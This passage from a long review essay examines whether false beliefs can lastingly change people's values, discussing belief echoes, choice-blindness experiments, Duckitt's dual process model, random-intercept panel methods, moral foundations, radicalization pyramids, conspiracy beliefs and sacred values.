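The political scientist Emily Thorson used simpler cases, in which she could be sure that the false belief had caused the attitude. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), participants read about a political candidate they had no earlier reason to like or dislike. Some read that he had taken campaign money from a convicted criminal, and some of those then immediately read a clear correction. Those who read the correction accepted that the accusation was false, but still rated him lower than people who had never seen it. Thorson called this remaining effect a belief echo.

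She described two ways this could happen. In the first, people reason about the accusations and may suspect that a man who attracts them has probably done something else wrong. That suspicion is another factual belief, so the attitude still depends on what the person thinks is true. The second is automatic: people often adjust their overall impression of someone as they read, then forget or neglect to adjust it back when one of the reasons for it turns out to be false. Something similar may happen when people weaken a moral principle because of false reports, and later remember the weakened principle but not the reports.

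An echo is an evaluation of one politician, which is much narrower than a value, and Thorson measured it soon after the correction. Echoes would matter more if they accumulated. Someone who heard a thousand false stories about a minority, and later learned that each was false, might still strongly dislike that minority. Her experiments did not test whether echoes add up in this way or fade as quickly as they form.

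Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, gave participants false beliefs about their own opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people in Lund, Sweden, marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the other side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they let 52% of the altered ones stand. Half of the participants also had to explain why they held each view, and many gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed.

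A few minutes later they rated the proposals again on paper. On a 100-point scale, ratings of the altered items had moved about 13 points further toward the false answer than ratings of unaltered items. A week later the difference was about 5 points. The shift came entirely from the alterations that people didn't notice. After a week, 41% of ratings for those items were still on the opposite side from the original answer, compared with 12% for unaltered items. That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people were less likely to notice alterations to opinions they held with little confidence. Having to explain the false answer made the immediate shift considerably larger. A second experiment with 232 people had the same main results.

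This fits Bem's idea that people learn what they think partly by observing what they have said and done. It also suggests how a false belief could keep its influence after it is corrected. A person who has spent years defending a position has produced many arguments for it, and those arguments remain when the falsehood is gone. But Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the trick only after the last measurement, so the experiment does not show that the new attitudes would survive a correction. The opinions were also about school and environmental policy, on which many people have no firm view, and they may have little to do with basic values.

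### When a correction fails to restore the old attitude

There are several possible reasons why someone might learn the truth and keep their position. The table shows what would tell them apart.

| Explanation | Did the false belief produce the attitude? | Does the person still hold the belief? | Would a better correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attitude never rested on the belief | No | No | No |
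| The person's values changed | Yes | No | No |
| The person did not accept the correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it convinced them |
| The correction was too small | Yes | Partly, or holds related ones | Yes |

Most experiments answer only some of these questions. The results on the number of immigrants fit the first explanation best, because the size of people's errors made no difference to how they responded. The improvement after five corrections about immigrants' characteristics suggests that smaller sets of corrections sometimes failed because they corrected too little or addressed the wrong fact. Researchers can check whether people accept a correction by paying them for accurate answers, which gives them a reason not to just repeat their party's position. Long conversations with AI models have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so much stronger corrections are available than a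 single sentence from the Census Bureau.

Thorson's results are the hardest to explain without some lasting effect of the falsehood. She created the attitude herself, and it did not return to its starting point even though her participants accepted the correction. But reading one false accusation is very unlikely to have changed their values. So when people who believed a falsehood for decades are corrected and their attitudes also fail to return, that is weaker evidence that their values changed.

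Researchers could measure values more directly by asking people to assume the correct facts for the sake of argument. For example, they could ask someone who opposes immigration how many immigrants the country should admit if immigrants were no more likely than citizens to be unemployed or commit crimes. If the answer differs greatly from the person's usual position, that position depends largely on their beliefs about unemployment and crime, whether or not they accept the statistics. If it doesn't, they may care about something else, such as cultural continuity. The researchers would then need to find out whether the person cared about it before acquiring the false beliefs.

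None of the experiments lasted long enough to reproduce what happens over years. The Fox viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN. They normally watched 14 hours of Fox a week, which is more than 700 hours a year, and many had probably been watching for much longer than a year. Their views on race did not shift, but we cannot tell whether this is because those views are basic values or because the viewers needed more time. They also kept the same families, friends and churches, which may have supported their old opinions.

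The experiments that plant falsehoods, by contrast, last only minutes, so participants have no time to form the habits, friendships and careers that might turn a mistaken conclusion into a lasting commitment. Researchers also can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a small effect by the number of years. Repeated exposure might add up, but it might also stop having any effect after the first few weeks, once a viewer has heard all the arguments. Settling the question would require deceiving people for ten years and then telling them the truth, which no ethics committee would approve.

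## Panel studies of whether beliefs or values move first

Experiments are too short to show what happens when people hold a false belief for years. Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, sometimes for more than a decade, so researchers can check whether people's view of the world changes before or after their values do. Panels rarely show what started a change, and few have asked about plainly false beliefs. But researchers have used them to test the most explicit theory of how people's factual view of the world could change their values.

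### Duckitt's dual process model

In 2001 the psychologist John Duckitt proposed that people develop right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) by separate routes, each of which passes through a belief about the social world. *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs*, by Milfont, Sibley and Osborne, describes both routes.

The route to RWA starts with a punitive upbringing, a conforming personality and threatening surroundings. These lead a person to see the world as dangerous, and therefore to want security and order, and so to favour obedience, convention and harsh punishment. The route to SDO starts with an unaffectionate upbringing, a tough-minded personality and surroundings marked by scarcity and inequality. These lead a person to see life as a competitive jungle, and therefore to want to be on the winning side, and so to favour some groups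 ranking above others. RWA predicts hostility to groups that seem threatening, such as drug dealers, while SDO predicts hostility to low-status groups.

Duckitt's model is unusually clear about how facts and values connect, with a belief in the middle of the chain and a change of priorities at the end. Buchanan's account, by contrast, leaves people's values intact, and Allport's evidence did not involve false beliefs. If a radio station convinced its listeners that killers roamed the streets, they would probably support more policing even if their values stayed the same. Duckitt's model predicts that they would also become keener on obedience in general, including in matters unrelated to crime, such as religion or which magazines people may read.

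Even this might not be a change of values, because a threat can also make an existing priority more urgent. If it did only that, RWA should fall again once the world looked safe. Duckitt and Sibley (2007) note that the items on both scales state social attitudes, that scores correlate more strongly with other attitudes and values than with behaviour, and that scores shift strongly when experimenters change the situation. A rise in someone's score is therefore better evidence of changed values if it outlasts the threat.

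### Tests of the model over time

Surveys taken at a single time mostly fit the model. In *Community-level diversity decreases right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, Osborne, Lilly and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 46 studies with 12,939 people. RWA was more than three times as strongly associated with seeing the world as dangerous as with seeing it as competitive. SDO was nearly seven times as strongly associated with seeing the world as competitive as with seeing it as dangerous. But the pattern is not universal. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* reports that 112 of 186 tests in eight countries confirmed a link between perceived threat and right-wing attitudes. In Russia, people who saw the world as dangerous were more, rather than less, in favour of equality.

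These correlations do not show whether the beliefs or the values came first. The earliest test over time followed 165 people for five months. Those who saw the world as more dangerous at the start increased in RWA, and those who saw it as more competitive increased in SDO, as Duckitt had predicted. But people who started with higher RWA also came to see the world as more dangerous, which he had not predicted.

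*The Dual Process Model of Ideology and Prejudice* (2013) compared 247 New Zealanders' answers from early 2008, before the financial crisis reached the country, with their answers from 2009, when the crisis was near its peak. Both predicted routes appeared again, as did effects in the opposite direction, this time from both RWA and SDO to people's worldviews.

Osborne and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 9,355 New Zealanders of European descent who answered the same questions in 2013 and 2014. The table shows how well each score predicted the other a year later, after adjusting for people's 2013 scores.

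| Score in 2013 | Score in 2014 | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | RWA | 0.060 | 0.013 to 0.108 |
| RWA | Dangerous world | 0.086 | 0.023 to 0.148 |
| Competitive world | SDO | 0.270 | 0.183 to 0.356 |
| SDO | Competitive world | −0.029 | −0.158 to 0.100 |

The first coefficient means that among people with the same RWA in 2013, those who scored one unit higher on seeing the world as dangerous had RWA scores 0.06 units higher on average a year later. The effect of RWA on perceived danger was at least as large. The path to SDO looks much stronger and seems to go in only one direction.

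However, the larger effect comes from the less factual questions. The survey measured each worldview with two statements. The statements about danger are factual claims, such as that there is probably no more street crime now than there ever was. But one of the statements about competition says that life isn't governed by survival of the fittest and that "we should let compassion and moral laws be our guide". Someone who rejects it may be rejecting compassion as a guide, which is close to what SDO measures, so part of the 0.270 could be one value predicting another. The effect of the more factual belief, about danger, was 0.060, and even this may be slightly inflated because one of the six RWA items also includes the claim that the country is in danger of being destroyed.

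Other panels have found similar two-way relations. *The relationships between internal and external threat and right-wing attitudes* surveyed 800 people three times and found that perceived threat and right-wing attitudes predicted each other. Sidanius, Kteily and colleagues (2013) looked at empathy, which the dual process model places before SDO. Among 4,466 New Zealanders surveyed a year apart, SDO tended to affect later empathy more than empathy affected later SDO.

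### Why lasting differences can look like change

All these studies used some version of the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each score from both scores at the previous survey. For RWA, it amounts to this:

RWA next year = *a* × RWA this year + *b* × perceived danger this year + chance

Even when seeing danger and being authoritarian have no effect on each other, *b* can be well above zero, so a positive *b* does not by itself show that seeing danger makes people more authoritarian.

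Suppose that a strict upbringing permanently raised both scores for some people, and that nothing has connected the two since. Each person's usual level is then the same on both scales, and their yearly scores vary randomly around it. If this variation is as large as the lasting differences between people, the best-fitting values of *a* and *b* are both 1/3. Perceived danger seems to predict increases in RWA because it gives a second indication of a person's usual level. Someone with average RWA but a high danger score this year is probably below their usual level of RWA, so their RWA will probably be higher next year. In the model, this return to normal appears as an effect of perceived danger.

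A random intercept fixes this problem by dividing each score into two parts:

score this year = the person's usual level + this year's departure from it

The random intercept is each person's usual level. Researchers then ask whether a year of unusually high perceived danger tends to come before a year of unusually high RWA in the same person. In the example it does not, so the new model would give a *b* of zero. An effect that remains after accounting for these usual levels is called a within-person effect.

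Separating a person's lasting trait from temporary changes takes at least three surveys, so none of the two-survey tests described above could have included a random intercept. Osborne and colleagues used a statistical method that reduces errors from individual questions but does not make this separation. It is therefore still uncertain whether a false sense of danger raises RWA within the same person, which is the prediction that matters most here.

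A random intercept removes only the influence of things that stay constant, such as upbringing. Losing a job could still lead a man first to see the world as more dangerous and then to become more authoritarian, without the change in belief causing the change in values.

### Which findings remain

*Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice* used ten annual surveys from New Zealand and separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. When someone's RWA or SDO rose above its usual level, their prejudice tended to increase the following year. This result supports the last step of Duckitt's model, from ideology to prejudice, but provides no evidence about the earlier step from belief to ideology.

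Milfont, Sibley and Osborne used the same New Zealand panel to study SDO, RWA and two factual beliefs, that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Their data cover 14 annual surveys from 2009 to 2022 and 72,910 people, though many answered only once or twice. Both beliefs are true, so people whose belief scores fell were becoming more mistaken. The table shows the within-person effects from one year to the next.

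| Change this year | Score next year | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDO rises | Climate beliefs | −0.047 | −0.057 |
| Climate beliefs rise | SDO | −0.032 | −0.028 |
| RWA rises | Climate beliefs | 0.008 (not significant) | −0.017 |
| Climate beliefs rise | RWA | 0.007 | 0.001 (not significant) |

In both sexes, SDO and climate beliefs changed in the order one would expect if each influenced the other. People who came to favour hierarchy more than usual were less convinced about climate change a year later, and people who became less convinced about climate change were more in favour of hierarchy a year later. The effects are very small. If a woman's climate beliefs fell one point below her usual level on the seven-point scale, the model predicts that her SDO would be about 0.03 points above its usual level the next year.

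Milfont and colleagues conclude that SDO influences climate beliefs more than the reverse, because its coefficients are significantly larger. But the size of the coefficients depends on the units of each scale. Answers about climate varied roughly one and a half times as widely as SDO scores. If departures from people's usual levels differ in the same proportion, a typical change in climate beliefs had at least as large an effect on SDO as a typical change in SDO had on climate beliefs. Milfont and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 674 New Zealand students that found only the effect of belief on SDO. In that study, climate denial predicted higher SDO five months later.

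It is not obvious why doubting climate science would make anyone favour hierarchy. People may drift toward a political camp and pick up its views on climate and equality at slightly different times. Or someone who decides climate scientists are lying may also become suspicious of other causes that the same people support.

British data suggest that political attitudes can change before values do. *Authoritarianism, Political Attitudes, and Vote Choice* (Vasilopoulos and Robinson, 2024) analysed four British Election Study surveys over two years. It measured authoritarianism by asking which qualities people think children should have, such as obedience or independence. These questions avoid the political content of the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale, and the answers do not depend much on how dangerous society is. When people became more hostile to immigration than usual for them,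 their authoritarianism rose afterwards, but rises in authoritarianism were not followed by greater hostility to immigration.

This is the best evidence in the panel studies for a path from false beliefs to values, although it covers only the second half, from opposition to immigration to values. Experiments that corrected several beliefs about immigrants at once showed that opposition to immigration is partly a derived attitude. If false beliefs about immigrants' crime rates make someone more hostile to immigration, and that hostility makes them value obedience in children more, then those beliefs have changed a value that has little to do with crime. But no study has followed the whole sequence in the same people, and Vasilopoulos and Robinson say that people may have changed how they answer the questions rather than how authoritarian they are.

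### When thinking about values changes beliefs

Panels can show whether beliefs or values move first, but only an experiment can deliberately change one of them. Barron and colleagues recruited 1,863 Americans in January 2020. The main comparison involved 760 of them, who judged how likely six factual claims were to be true. Half first said how far they agreed with a moral statement related to each claim. For example, they said whether people should be allowed to migrate freely between countries before they judged whether free movement of labour benefits all countries economically. The researchers chose claims without a clear scientific consensus and gave nobody any new information.

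Thinking about values did not shift the average belief, but it pushed left and right further apart. The gap between the two sides was 0.27 points on a five-point scale among people who had not seen the moral statements and 0.47 among those who had. People on the right moved about 0.12 points towards the typical beliefs of their side, and people on the left about 0.07 towards theirs. Barron and colleagues had predicted that the gap would widen, but their advance plan did not specify this calculation. The result was similar when they divided people by party or by their vote in 2016.

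The questions may have reminded people of their political side as much as of their values. Barron and colleagues think conformity is a likely explanation, because people's beliefs moved towards those of their own side rather than just becoming more extreme. The experiment also made existing values more prominent without changing them, and measured beliefs immediately afterwards. Donations to related charities did not change noticeably.

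It still shows that values and factual beliefs can become associated without any false information. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that this had happened with hostility to immigration and overestimates of its size. In a survey, people whose dislike of immigration had shaped their beliefs about its size would look much like people whom false reports had turned against it.

### Politics and the moral foundations

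According to moral foundations theory, people's political views grow out of quick, intuitive judgements about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If so, these moral concerns should come before political views and predict how those views change. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* with three panels: more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online.

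Political views were more stable than answers to the moral questions. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals* reports that ideology was two or three times better at predicting later moral foundations, while moral foundations did not predict later ideology. Hatemi told Khazan, in *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*, that people adjust their moral standards to suit their political beliefs. In their summary, the researchers more cautiously describe "some evidence" that ideology is the better predictor.

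The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped to develop the theory, objects mainly to the measurements. In *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), he responded to an earlier study of the Australian data by some of the same researchers. He pointed out that the study's first survey measured each foundation with only two questions, against 23 for political ideology. In his own data from 28,596 people, the two-question scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the standard six-question scales. He compared this to judging whether two mountains had changed by photographing one and having his eight-year-old son draw the other, which would make the second mountain seem to change a great deal.

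Poor measurement could also make ideology look like the cause. In a cross-lagged model, errors in measuring one variable hide some of its influence and can make the better-measured variable look more influential than it is. In response, Hatemi and colleagues added the two American samples and found no sign that measurement problems explained their earlier results. Haidt told Khazan that events such as the election of Donald Trump might have changed the politics of people in those samples without changing their moral foundations. Hatemi maintains that the Australian study used the questions recommended at the time.

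Haidt also disputes what the theory predicts. He argues that someone may become a little more compassionate after travelling in a poor country without changing party, because political identity is social and hard to give up. He also argues that people can change their politics while their moral foundations stay the same. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if moral foundations fail to predict political change, that no longer counts strongly against the theory. Haidt does agree that people adjust their stated values to suit their party.

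The dispute matters for false beliefs mostly because they might change values indirectly. Ideology is not a factual belief, so even a clear result would not show that factual beliefs change values. But a false belief can bring someone into a political camp. If being in the camp then shapes their answers about loyalty and authority, those answers may stay the same after they drop the belief, as long as they remain in the camp. False beliefs about danger probably affect loyalty, authority and purity most. Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*, cite research linking these three values to seeing the world as dangerous, and a competitive worldview to less concern with care and fairness.

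### How stable values are in adulthood

Adults mostly keep their position relative to other people on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO). In the study by Osborne and colleagues, the coefficient linking one year's score to the next was 0.92 for RWA and 0.65 for SDO. The ten-year New Zealand study also found that both, along with prejudice, were highly stable from year to year.

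But everyone's scores can shift while their ranking stays the same. Between 2009 and 2022, average social dominance orientation in the New Zealand panel fell from 2.46 to 2.07 among women and from 2.82 to 2.52 among men, on a seven-point scale. Average right-wing authoritarianism also fell by about a third of a point. New people joining the panel may explain some of this, but the declines are many times larger than the within-person effects of climate beliefs.

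People's worldviews are also fairly stable, although events can shift them. Syropoulos and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.93 over five months and above 0.60 over a year. In their own panel of 1,600 Americans, people saw the world as more dangerous in August 2021 than in April 2020, but not significantly more competitive. The increase was larger among conservatives, white people and older people. Those sixteen months included a deadly pandemic and an attack on the US Capitol, so a stronger sense of danger was not necessarily a mistake.

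Attitudes seem to last longer when people regard them as moral. In one study, 454 American students rated alcohol twice, about two months apart, and said how much their view reflected their core moral beliefs. A one-point difference in the first rating predicted a 0.83-point difference in the second among students who saw the matter as more moral, and a 0.67-point difference among those who saw it as less moral. Four more studies supported the same conclusion. The five studies covered 19 topics, and the size of the effect varied by topic.

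A false belief might therefore have a longer effect if it turns a practical question into a moral one. For example, someone who opposes a vaccine because they think the manufacturer knowingly poisoned children may hold on to that objection longer than someone who thinks the vaccine does not work. There is also some evidence that people with moralised attitudes resist practical arguments more than moral ones, which would make a purely factual correction less effective. But these studies lasted two months at most and did not correct any false beliefs.

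Little is known about why moral judgements change. One comparison found that answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were about as stable as judgements about sacrificing one person to save others. When people's judgements did change, the researchers could not easily explain the change as a result of people reconsidering their reasons. If most moral change happens without reasoning, new facts may not reverse it.

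### What a two-way relation means for the correction test

If values also shape beliefs, people with false beliefs about the world may have had their unusual values first. A survey that finds both in the same person therefore doesn't show whether the false beliefs affected the values. Even very large panels are less informative about causes than studies in which something unrelated to people's values determined what they were told, such as a hill in the path of a radio signal or the year a province changed its textbooks.

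The relation could also undo a successful correction. Suppose alarming news makes a man more authoritarian, and he then learns that the news was false. His sense of danger falls, but his RWA stays higher than before, so he finds the next alarming story more believable. A researcher who visits a year later may conclude that he never accepted the correction, when he had accepted it and later returned to the old belief. To tell the difference, the researcher would have to measure his beliefs and values soon after the correction and again later.

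This pull towards the old belief is weak in the New Zealand data. How long a raised value would last by itself matters much more, and the two kinds of model give very different estimates of this. Suppose a false belief raises someone's sense of danger by one unit for ten years, which would add 0.06 to their RWA each year by Osborne and colleagues' estimate. In their model, about 0.92 of any increase in RWA carries over to the next year. In the within-person model of Milfont and colleagues, only about 0.17 of a departure from the person's usual level does. The table ignores the smaller effect of RWA on perceived danger.

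| Increase in RWA | If 0.92 carries over | If 0.17 carries over |
|---|---|---|
| After one year of the false belief | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| After ten years of the false belief | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| One year after a full correction | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Five years after a full correction | 0.28 | Practically zero |

If the first figure is right, a long-held false belief changes values about seven times as much as one year of the belief does, and most of that change remains five years after the person learns the truth. If the second is right, ten years of the false belief have barely more effect than one year, and nearly all of the effect disappears within a year of the correction. The first figure is probably too high because it includes lasting differences between people that the belief did not cause. The second is probably too low because random errors in a short questionnaire look like changes that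 vanish by the next survey.

The random intercept also makes lasting change hard to detect, because it assumes that each person's usual level stays fixed for the whole panel. The model is designed to pick up temporary movements around that level. If a man came to believe a falsehood in 1990 and grew steadily more authoritarian until 2005, a panel that started in 2009 would include that change in his usual level, along with the effects of his upbringing, and leave it out of the within-person effects. Small within-person effects are therefore weak evidence that entrenched beliefs do not change values. To detect a lasting change, a panel would have to start before the false belief spread and continue for years after people had given it up.

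## Radicalization, conspiracy beliefs and sacred values

Members of extremist movements often believe false things for years, and some later leave, so they are natural cases for the correction test. Their values also seem to have changed the most obviously, since some come to kill for a cause they once ignored. But terrorism researchers have found that people's actions are a poor guide to their beliefs, and there are good reasons to think the same is true of their values.

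### Radical opinions and radical actions

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radicalization with two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions, and places most people near the bottom of both. Many early models instead described a single path, on which a person adopts extreme ideas and then acts on them.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
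|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to use violence for the cause | Breaks the law by attacking civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law in other ways |
| Lower middle | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels on the way up or down, and someone's place in one pyramid is a poor predictor of their place in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko compare polls with rough counts of known militants and estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which amounts to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds had taken part in jihadist action.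 The 99% is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also describes people who justify violence, and the share who never act might be lower among those who feel a duty to commit it.

Many people also act without radical ideas. They may join a militant group to help a friend, gain status, take revenge or escape personal problems, and some adopt the ideology only after joining.

A large American study, *Bridging the gap between radical beliefs and violent behavior* (2025), supports treating radical opinion and violent action as separate. It covered 2,103 people involved in far-right, far-left or jihadist extremism. Those with stronger ideological commitment were more likely to have gone no further than civil disobedience, but no more likely to have committed violence directly (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no relationship). Among the jihadists, however, commitment did predict violence.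 Everyone in the study was already an extremist, so the results can't show how much their beliefs set them apart from the general public.

### The exchange with Peels

In 2025 the philosopher Rik Peels argued that belief may matter more than the weak correlation suggests. He proposed broader definitions of extreme belief and extreme action, and pointed to politically active groups, whose members are probably acting on their beliefs. His *What Is It to Explain Extremism?* (2025) also distinguishes explaining extremism from predicting it.

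*Explaining Terrorism in Terms of INUS Conditions* develops a related idea. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A common example is a short circuit that burns down a house. Short circuits rarely start fires unless something flammable is nearby, and houses burn down for other reasons, but the short circuit still explains this fire. Similarly, a false belief might explain one man's attack when combined with a grievance, a friend in the movement and access to a weapon, even though most people with the belief are harmless.

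A belief can be essential to violence and still correlate only weakly with it. Suppose 50,000 people in a population of one million hold a radical opinion, and 500 take part in violence.

| How many of the 500 hold the opinion | Share of holders who are violent | Share of others who are violent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.05 |
| 5%, as in the whole population | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 |

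In the top row, only people with the opinion become violent, yet the correlation is only 0.10 because violence is so rare. In the middle row, people with the opinion are 19 times as likely to be violent as people without it, but police who watched everyone with the opinion would be watching 49,750 people who never become violent.

McCauley and Moskalenko (2025), in *Belief and Behavior in Radicalization*, replied that broader definitions do not obviously solve this problem, because the beliefs are already too common to predict such rare acts. More than half of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought that the war on terrorism was a war on Islam. If that counted as an extreme belief, the correlation in the example could not rise much above 0.02. They agree that politically active groups probably act on their beliefs, but ask how anyone would identify such groups or intervene in them.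 They also describe how people adjust their beliefs to fit their actions and their actions to fit their beliefs, but they consider the effect of belief on action weak.

McCauley and Moskalenko have the better argument about prediction, and a government that treats everyone with a radical opinion as a threat will mostly harass harmless people. But explaining what caused a person's values is a different task, and Peels is right that a weak correlation settles very little there. It also doesn't show that belief was essential. To show that, researchers would need to know how many of the violent people already held the belief before they joined. *Sacred violence*, a British government report, adds that ideology separates terrorism from other violent crime. That may be true of the movement as a whole even if many members joined because of their friends.

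### Why inaction is weak evidence about values

A false belief could change many people's values while making few of them violent. Violence also requires an opportunity, some skill and a willingness to risk prison or death. Humam al-Balawi posted jihadist messages online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then crossed into Afghanistan and blew himself up at a CIA base. His views may have changed little over that time, but the mission gave him the means to act on them.

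In the worked example at the start, propaganda might cut the weight someone places on a minority's rights from 3 to 0.4. That person could approve of an attack on the minority but not take part, because they have children and a job. Researchers who counted only attacks would miss the change in values, which would be more likely to appear in how the person voted, what they taught their children or whether they helped a neighbour in trouble.

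A high place in the opinion pyramid also doesn't prove that someone's values have changed. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a type of lone attacker they call "caring-compelled", a socially connected and even idealistic person with unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. If such a person falsely believes that soldiers are murdering children, they may feel a duty to fight because of the same sympathy that would otherwise have led them to become a nurse. The false belief has then changed what they feel obliged to do, but not their underlying sympathy.

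In 2010, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 people involved in terrorism inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy. The terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam, which suggests that doctrine alone had not driven them to violence. Only the terrorists loathed Western society and culture, which is closer to a value than a complaint about foreign policy is. However, they may have acquired this loathing after they joined, from friends who already felt that way.

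### Conspiracy beliefs and the Capitol riot

A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, usually that a small group is secretly causing harm. Someone who cares about democracy and believes that officials stole an election has a reason to support forceful resistance. They would lose that reason if they learned that the count was honest.

Jesse Koster and colleagues first surveyed 372 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, as Dolan (2026) reports on the psychology news site PsyPost. Voters who believed the election was rigged were more likely to justify the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and so were those who took part in ordinary politics, for example by attending rallies. Voters who both held this belief and took part in politics were the most likely to justify the attack.

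In an experiment with another 751 Trump voters, half read an invented blog post supporting the theory of widespread election fraud, and half read one denying it. The posts slightly changed what people believed about the election. Overall, those who read the supporting post were no more likely than the others to justify the riot, but political activity was much more strongly associated with justifying it among them.

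This pattern could arise without any change in values, because the same false belief has a larger effect on someone who cares more about the outcome. People who go to rallies probably care more than others about who wins. The experiment also compared two opposing posts, so part of the difference may have come from the denial calming active voters. The researchers did not randomly assign political activity, and active voters may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they already distrusted the other party.

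Di Cicco, Molinario and colleagues (2025), in *From conspiracies to insurgence*, tested a broader theory that violent extremism grows out of a need, a narrative and a network. The need is for personal significance, or to matter and be respected. The narrative is an account of how to satisfy that need, and the network consists of others who approve. Di Cicco and colleagues treated conspiracy beliefs as the narrative.

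In a general sample of 609 Americans, the need for significance, conspiracy beliefs and supportive networks each separately predicted violent political engagement. The need for significance was more strongly related to such engagement among people whose networks approved of it. The researchers also expected to find the interaction among all three factors that the full theory predicts, but it appeared only in the other sample, of 570 Republicans who strongly supported Trump. In that sample, the need for significance was most closely linked to violent engagement in people with both strong conspiracy beliefs and supportive networks.

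These results suggest that a false belief is most dangerous among people who already have a need it can meet and whose friends would approve of violence. Removing the belief would leave the need and the friends in place, so a person might find another justification for the same violence.

In *The psychological factors associated with acting on a conspiracy theory*, Dolan (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more likely to act on a conspiracy belief when they are certain of it and think it relevant to their daily decisions. A survey that measures only agreement with a conspiracy theory will therefore group people who have reorganised their lives around it with people who find it plausible but rarely think about it.

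### Whether the outlook comes before the belief

Surveys taken at one time cannot show whether conspiracy beliefs change people or appeal to people who are already different. The few studies that follow the same people over time give little support to the idea that the beliefs change them. *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs, and distrust or precarity* (Adamus, Šrol and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 925 adults three times. In an ordinary cross-lagged model, conspiracy beliefs appeared to make people feel less financially secure, and conspiracy beliefs and distrust of institutions appeared to strengthen each other. A model that isolated within-person effects did not confirm this, so stable differences between people may have produced the apparent influence.

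Such effects are also hard to detect because people seldom change their minds about conspiracy theories. In a study published in 2024, Matt Williams and colleagues questioned about 500 Australians and New Zealanders every month for half a year and found that few moved between belief and disbelief. When a belief barely changes during a study, researchers can learn little about the effects of changing it. Neither of these studies measured values.

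Reddit, a website divided into communities by topic, provides a longer record. In *Early linguistic fingerprints of online users who engage with conspiracy communities*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) studied people who at some point commented in r/conspiracy, which has more than two million subscribers. They trained computer models to distinguish these people from other users by the language of their comments in popular communities unrelated to conspiracies.

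The models were right about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were much less accurate at identifying people who commented in r/MensRights (69%) or r/AskReddit (60%). Median accuracy was 87% with only comments written before people first posted in r/conspiracy, and 88% with comments written afterwards. Some of the differences were detectable years before the first post. Corso and colleagues conclude that these users already had a conspiratorial outlook and went looking for others who shared it, and that the community did not radicalize them.

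That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Corso and colleagues trained separate models on the earlier and later comments, so the models could distinguish a group of users from everyone else equally accurately both times, even if the group's writing had changed a great deal. The researchers did find that a small set of features remained important over time, which makes a large change less likely. But many people read a forum, or watch videos on the same subject, long before they write anything, so their first comment doesn't mark their first exposure. The models also measure word choice, and someone could keep the same style while coming to care much less about the people the theories accuse.

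The study still suggests that many of those who join the forum were already unusual, perhaps in their values too. This makes it less plausible that, as a common account has it, the forum changes how ordinary people think.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse the kind of trade-off that the worked example assumes. A value is sacred when its holder will not give it up for money or other material gain. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, a 2007 paper by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, reports experiments on such values with about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students.

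Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. Settlers would give up land in the West Bank and Gaza, and refugees would give up the right to return to homes in what is now Israel. Some participants considered only this deal. Others considered a version that added a material benefit, such as large payments over many years, or one in which the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

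Nearly half of the settlers said that giving up the land was never permissible, whatever the benefits. Participants with such absolute views responded to the added money with more anger or disgust and greater support for violence, even though it improved the deal. Participants who did not treat the issue as sacred did not have this reaction. Those with absolute views became less opposed to the deal when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

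Sacred values are easily confused with basic values in Sen's sense, but they are tested differently. Researchers test whether a value is sacred by varying what they offer the person to give it up. To test whether it is basic, they ask whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. A settler might refuse any sum for a hill because he believes that God promised it to his ancestors, but he might sell it if he lost his faith. The hill is sacred to him, but his attachment to it is not basic. Someone who would enjoy music whatever the facts were, but would miss a concert for fifty pounds, has a basic value that is not sacred.

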